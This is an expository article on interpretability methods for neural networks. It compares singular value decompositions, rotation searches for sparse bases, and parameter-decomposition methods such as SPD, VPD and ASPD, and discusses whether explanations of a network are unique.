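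In language models, the agreement is partial. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the singular values of weight matrices from BERT, Pythia and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with those expected from a random matrix. It treats a match as a sign that training has left little structure. Some types of matrix were close to random, while others differed from a random matrix in both their largest and smallest singular values.

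*Small Singular Values Matter* then compares the singular vectors with the principal components of the models' internal signals, and reports that the two overlapped considerably wherever the singular values departed from the random pattern. The overlap at small singular values matters for interpretation because methods that keep only the largest ones would discard directions that reflect structure in the data.

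The principal components and singular vectors appear to agree only to a limited extent in DEERNet's first layer. The layer's inputs come straight from the simulated signals, so only the weights can adapt. Since the notch disappeared when Sule and colleagues descrambled the layer with noise, the principal components for real signals must differ from the singular vectors in their directions, their order or both.

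## Do bases and components learned by training agree with computed ones?

The smoothness criterion is quadratic in P, so an eigendecomposition solves it. But a reader may prefer sparse weights, most of which are close to zero, or local weights, where each input affects only a few outputs. Finding a basis that meets these criteria generally requires a search. Newer methods also train the components of the explanation.

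### Why sparsity needs a search

A sum of squares cannot measure sparsity, because a rotation preserves it. The lists (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have a sum of squares of 1, although only (1, 0) is sparse. Their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.5, so we can look for sparse weights by maximising

F = Σᵢ Σⱼ (PW)ᵢⱼ⁴.

Statisticians call this criterion quartimax and use it in factor analysis, which explains many measurements with a few underlying factors. Varimax, a more common variant, maximises the variance of the squared entries within each row of PW.

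To see why an eigensolver cannot find the maximum, take one row p of P and let w₁, w₂, … be the columns of W. The slope of this row's contribution to F is

4M(p)p, where M(p) = Σⱼ (pᵀwⱼ)² wⱼwⱼᵀ.

M changes with p, so there is no single matrix whose eigenvectors we could compute.

With only two neurons, a formula still gives the best rotation. A column of length r at angle θ contributes r⁴(¾ + ¼ cos 4(θ + α)) to the score after a rotation by α. These terms add up to a constant plus a cosine in 4α, which has four equally high peaks, 90 degrees apart. The solutions at these peaks differ only in the order and signs of the two neurons. For larger layers, a common procedure applies this formula to one pair of neurons at a time until no pair improves the score.

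That procedure can stop at a false maximum. In one example, a layer has four neurons and eight inputs. Each of the first four inputs connects to a different neuron, with weight 1.1. Each of the last four connects to every neuron, with weights of ½ or −½ that form an orthogonal matrix H. The weight matrix is therefore 1.1I and H side by side.

| P | First four inputs | Last four inputs | F |
|---|---|---|---|
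| Identity | One neuron each | Four neurons each | 6.86 |
| Hᵀ | Four neurons each | One neuron each | 5.46 |

Any small rotation away from Hᵀ or the identity lowers F, so a gradient search that starts close to Hᵀ stays there, even though F is higher at the identity. With smoothness, the starting point affects only signs, phases and speed, but here it can determine which inputs look simple.

An eigendecomposition would not single out a basis for this layer, because WWᵀ = 2.21I and every direction is therefore an eigenvector. Varimax would not help either, because every row of PW has the same length whatever P is, so varimax ranks the bases exactly as F does.

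### Learned rotations of a digit classifier

One informal experiment searched for local effects in a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. The experimenter inserted a rotation after each nonlinear function and merged its inverse with the next weight matrix. The search minimised a sum over the entries of each layer's Jacobian J, its matrix of slopes:

−Σ 1/(|Jᵢⱼ| + 0.1).

A lower score means more entries are near zero. The list (1, 0) scores −10.9, and (0.71, 0.71) scores −2.5. The experimenter chose this formula because it rewards actual zeros, whereas many common measures also reward small nonzero numbers.

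The search was restricted to rotations by varying an unrestricted matrix B, forming the antisymmetric matrix A = B − Bᵀ, and using its matrix exponential, exp(A), as the rotation. Amey and colleagues had decided against using the matrix exponential. The search began at the pixels, whose positions already have a meaning. It found a rotation that made the first layer's Jacobian sparse, then kept that rotation fixed while finding the next.

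The results were preliminary. The middle layer changed drastically and its Jacobian became much sparser, while the first and last layers hardly improved. For the last layer, the search returned the identity matrix. If the search started from the identity matrix, it may not have moved, as can happen with smoothness.

The published pictures appear to show the Jacobian J for a single input. If we can rotate both sides of a single Jacobian, no search can beat the singular value decomposition (SVD), J = UΣVᵀ. It gives UᵀJV = Σ, which has at most one non-zero entry in each row and column, and no matrix of the same rank has fewer non-zero entries. It is harder to find one basis that works for all inputs and also suits the next layer. The local interaction basis addresses this by averaging JᵀJ, which is quadratic in J, over inputs. The experimenter did not report comparing the search result with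 a computed basis or repeating the search from different starting points.

Readers of the experiment suggested a more revealing test: choose the basis of a hidden layer twice, once to make the effects entering the layer sparse and once to make the effects leaving it sparse. If the two bases mostly matched, that would be evidence that the basis reflects the network rather than the search method. The experimenter doubted that they would match.

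### Components that outnumber the dimensions

A basis cannot give every feature its own direction if a network represents more features than its layers have dimensions. This can happen through superposition, in which features that rarely occur together share neurons. Parameter decomposition allows for superposition by writing the weights as a sum of parameter components, which may outnumber the dimensions, instead of using a basis.

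The simplest component of a matrix is a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ, which measures how much of the direction v an input contains and adds that multiple of u to the output. The SVD writes W as a sum of rank-one matrices whose u directions are perpendicular to one another, as are their v directions. Without that condition, W can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many other ways.

For example, if three unit vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each is used as both u and v, the three rank-one matrices add up to 1.5I. Rotating all three vectors by the same angle gives the same total, and so do two perpendicular components with gains of 1.5. The weights alone don't determine which of these sums to use, so a method has to add further requirements.

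Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, require that the network need only a few components for any given input. They call the rank-one pieces subcomponents, since several of them may belong to one larger component. Their method, SPD, trains the subcomponents in four steps:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, whose entries training can adjust.
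2. For each input, predict the causal importance g of every subcomponent, a number from 0 (the network can do without it) to 1 (the network needs all of it). A very small neural network makes each prediction from the product of v and the layer's input.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Run the network with the masked weights, compute the losses, and adjust both the subcomponents and the predictions by gradient descent.

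A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. The method minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents;
- the change in the network's output when every layer has random masks;
- the same change when only one layer at a time has them;
- the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, which pushes the importances towards zero.

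Without random masks, the method would only test removing all unimportant subcomponents together, and training could produce a separate subcomponent for every training example, each reproducing one answer. Random masks leave many of these subcomponents partly switched on, which spoils the output. The masks also make two subcomponents that cancel each other on some input both count as important, because removing both has no effect but removing only one changes the output.

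Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on five small networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including a type that passes many rarely active inputs through fewer hidden neurons. SPD recovered the mechanisms in all five. An earlier method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, had succeeded on three of these networks, but only within a very narrow range of settings, and users had to guess how many components would be active at once.

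### When learned components would match singular vectors

If a layer's true components are perpendicular on both sides and have different gains, they are its singular vectors, and the SVD finds them without training. If they are not perpendicular, the SVD mixes them.

Suppose a layer has two detectors, one for the input direction (1, 0) and one for (0.6, 0.8), and each writes to its own neuron. Then W has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and WWᵀ has rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). The SVD's output directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so each combines the two detectors in equal amounts. The separate detectors also add up to W, and a method such as SPD could select them instead if most inputs needed only one detector. But an input along (1, 0) also activates the second detector at 0.6 of its full strength, and whether that matters depends on the later layers.

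The SVD is computed without using the data or the later layers, whereas SPD uses both to determine its components. Agreement between the two would therefore be informative, but we should not expect it in general.

### VPD on a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found that random masks rarely include the worst cases. When they trained with random masks alone, they could find combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal made the model worse than random guessing.

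Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds a loss that uses the most damaging masks found by gradient ascent. The masks are adjusted to increase the error, while training adjusts the subcomponents to reduce it. VPD keeps the loss with random masks, but each step now covers a random selection of weight matrices. A remainder matrix holds any difference between W and the sum of the subcomponents, and VPD penalises its size.

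The fifth loss discourages subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. A subcomponent with full importance at s positions in a batch of text adds about s log₂(1 + s) to this loss. One subcomponent with full importance at eight positions adds about 25.4, but splitting its jobs between two subcomponents, with four positions each, reduces the total to about 18.6.

Bushnaq and colleagues started with 38,912 subcomponents across the model's 24 weight matrices. After training, 9,972 had a non-negligible average importance, and about 205 were needed at each position in a text. An SVD gives up to 768 singular directions per matrix, or 18,432 in total, so the trained method ended with only about half as many components, even though it permits more components than dimensions.

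The difference is most striking in the second layer's attention, the part of the layer that selects which earlier words to use. One of its 768 × 768 matrices had only 15 subcomponents that mattered. If the matrix has full rank, as trained matrices usually do, 15 rank-one subcomponents cannot add up to it, so most of its directions must lie in subcomponents with almost no importance or in the remainder. An SVD would keep these directions and rank them by gain, which does not measure whether the model needs them.

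The decomposition matches the original model closely but not exactly. The table gives the model's prediction error, where lower is better, and the share of the original training computation that would produce an equally good model.

| Weights in use | Prediction error | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
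| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

Adversarial masks do more damage. The divergence between the masked and original models' predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for bad masks, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues would like better but not complete robustness, because unused parts of a network each add a little random noise to the output, and an unrestricted adversary could keep only the parts whose noise pushes in the same direction.

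Based on the sizes that Bushnaq and colleagues give, the network that predicts importances has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model under study. A reader can inspect the subcomponents without this network, but the claim that only 205 of them matter at a given position depends on it. An SVD needs no such network, but it also doesn't show how many components matter at a given position.

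### Do repeated runs find the same components?

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD five times on the same model, changing only the random seed. For each subcomponent in one run, they found the cosine similarity to its closest match in another run, then averaged these values. An average of 1 would mean a perfect match. The last column gives the same comparison for untrained subcomponents.

| Part of the subcomponent | After training | Before training |
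|---|---|---|
| Output direction u | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Input direction v | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole matrix uvᵀ | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The runs therefore agree far more than expected by chance, but a cosine of 0.5 is still an angle of 60 degrees. The value for whole matrices is lower partly because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines for u and v, and 0.48 × 0.52 is about 0.25. Grouping the subcomponents into larger components raised the average only to 0.32.

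An average of 0.5 could mean that most subcomponents match moderately well, or that some match almost exactly and others not at all. In the second case, if the same subcomponents matched in every run, explanations that use only those would be safe to rely on.

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues repeatedly trained transcoders, separate networks that imitate a layer using units that are rarely active. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output scored 0.81 or 0.61, depending on the type. Those trained only on the model's final output scored 0.44 or 0.35, about the same as VPD or slightly worse. Much of the disagreement between runs may therefore come from training on the final output, which constrains the intermediate signals less.

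The number of subcomponents in use was more stable than their directions. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times that of the main run, and the number in use, under a stricter definition of use, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, by contrast, nearly every extra unit came into use. In a small transcoder, 57 per cent of the units had more than one match in a version eight times as large, which suggests that broad units had split into narrower ones. Only 2.7 per cent of VPD's subcomponents had more than one match when the number available grew eightfold.

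Other settings matter more, and the weight on the importance loss is among the most sensitive. Setting it too high makes the decomposition collapse and reproduce the model poorly, while setting it too low leaves too many subcomponents active at once. Too little weight on the frequency loss gives fewer subcomponents, each with more unrelated functions, so a reader would describe one mechanism where another setting gives two.

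Even an implementation detail can change the result. The original SPD code allowed masks to fall slightly below zero. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this caused instability, and that preventing it removed much of the spurious splitting they had seen in SPD at high importance weights.

The SVD of a fixed matrix doesn't depend on a random seed, and it is unique up to signs if the gains are distinct. But repeatability alone is not evidence that the singular vectors are the network's mechanisms, because a calculation can return the same mixture of two detectors every time. Bushnaq and colleagues use the SVD as an analogy for their method, but they appear to have compared VPD only with transcoders. A direct comparison with the SVD would keep the singular vectors fixed, train the same kind of network to predict their importance, and count how many are needed at each position for a given error.

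Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the disagreement between runs matters. They think it quite possible that there is a whole space of equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one. Many different weight settings can solve the same task, and they suggest that a network's weights may likewise have many equally good descriptions.

### Using activations to choose the components

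A weight matrix generally has many possible decompositions. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses the model's activations, the signals inside it, to choose among them. Its method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), learns a list of features that describe the activations and ties each feature to one rank-one weight component, which is on when that feature is active and off otherwise.

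If gₜ꜀ is 1 or 0 according to whether feature c is active at position t, the components have to reproduce the matrix's own output:

Wxₜ ≈ Σ꜀ gₜ꜀ u꜀(v꜀ᵀxₜ).

A second loss trains the features to reproduce the activations, and a fixed limit keeps the average number of active features low. ASPD can learn from the output of the matrix under study, whereas VPD has to backpropagate through all the later layers.

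Cao and colleagues tested VPD's requirements about the weights and about removing components independently, found mixed or negative effects, and left both out of ASPD. ASPD's loss therefore doesn't require the components to add up to W. They only have to approximate W's output on typical inputs when the right ones are switched on. This makes ASPD less of a rewriting of the weights than SPD or VPD, and much less of one than a basis change is.

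To compare methods, Cao and colleagues decomposed only one matrix in each of three language models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. They used 24,576 components for GPT-2 and 36,864 for each of the other two. Training used two billion words or word fragments, with an average of 32 components active.

One test checked whether the components had recognisable meanings by giving a language model five texts, four that activated one component and one that belonged to another, and asking it to pick the odd one out. On Gemma, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time for ASPD and 20 per cent for VPD, which is the rate expected from guessing. The sets of texts that activated different components also overlapped less for ASPD, by 0.03 on average compared with 0.44 for VPD.

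VPD's low score is surprising because Bushnaq and colleagues found its subcomponents about as recognisable as transcoder units on their own model. Depth may be the reason, as Cao and colleagues argue. They report that VPD improved when they added the loss on the matrix's own output, although it still did worse than ASPD. The settings may also have contributed. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend providing at most about twice as many subcomponents as the model needs, and they gave no matrix more than 3,584. The Gemma comparison used about ten times that number.

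Neither test measures whether a second training run would find the same components. Activations rule out some decompositions, but the features are also learned by training, and changing a transcoder's size can split its features. Some of the ambiguity about how to decompose the weights could therefore become ambiguity about which features to use. The higher agreement between locally trained transcoders is a reason to expect ASPD to be more repeatable than VPD, though repeated runs would have to confirm it.

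Cao and colleagues did not include the SVD in their comparison of four methods, although they describe earlier work with it as limited in interpretability. They also compared ASPD with an established explanation of how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Earlier researchers had assigned roles to particular attention units, such as detecting the repeated name. ASPD found weight components for several of these roles without using the earlier labels. The two methods can agree in this way about what the parts do even if the underlying matrices differ.

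### Counting the explanations of one network

In very small networks, researchers can list competing explanations instead of sampling them through repeated runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They counted the explanations that passed the usual tests.

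There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". Both are correct for every input but use different intermediate steps. Explaining the network requires identifying which steps it uses and which neurons carry them out.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logical operation consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

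They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed those neurons' values and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks.

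Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts depend on what makes two explanations different. Méloux and colleagues treat explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this standard, adding one redundant neuron to a circuit can produce a new explanation, though a reader might consider it a minor variation. Keeping only the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation.

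The tests were also less strict than those in parameter decomposition. A circuit passed if it worked with everything else removed, whereas VPD requires good results whichever combination of the other parts is removed. Applying that requirement to the XOR networks would show how many of the 45,543 explanations meet it. But Méloux and colleagues considered only the original neurons, so allowing rotated bases or learned components would add candidate explanations.

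### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss one reply, that an explanation needs only to predict and control behaviour. They describe a dispute over a method that uses gradient descent to match an algorithm to directions in a network. Critics objected that changing the network along those directions could activate normally dormant pathways, so the explanation would misrepresent how the network works. Defenders answered that the explanation still predicted and controlled the output.

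Two explanations of a network that agree on the tests so far may disagree on a new input or after a change to the weights. By contrast, physicists can prove that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics are equivalent, so the two make the same predictions even though they describe motion with different quantities.

Méloux and colleagues warn that their networks are far simpler than language models, so the ambiguity might not carry over. They add that anyone who expects it to disappear at larger scales should show why. If uniqueness matters, they recommend stricter criteria that require an explanation to account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for any part it leaves out.

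Bushnaq and colleagues applied the practical standard to one subcomponent, which was active when their model was about to complete an emoticon such as ":)". They chose this case because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. By changing the subcomponent's output direction by hand, they successfully made the model write "o" instead. They compared this manual edit with a conventional small update to the same weight matrix, learned from examples. With 947 examples, the conventional update achieved a better balance between the intended change and side effects than the manual edit. With ten examples, it caused fewer side effects than the manual edit in the surrounding text but more elsewhere.
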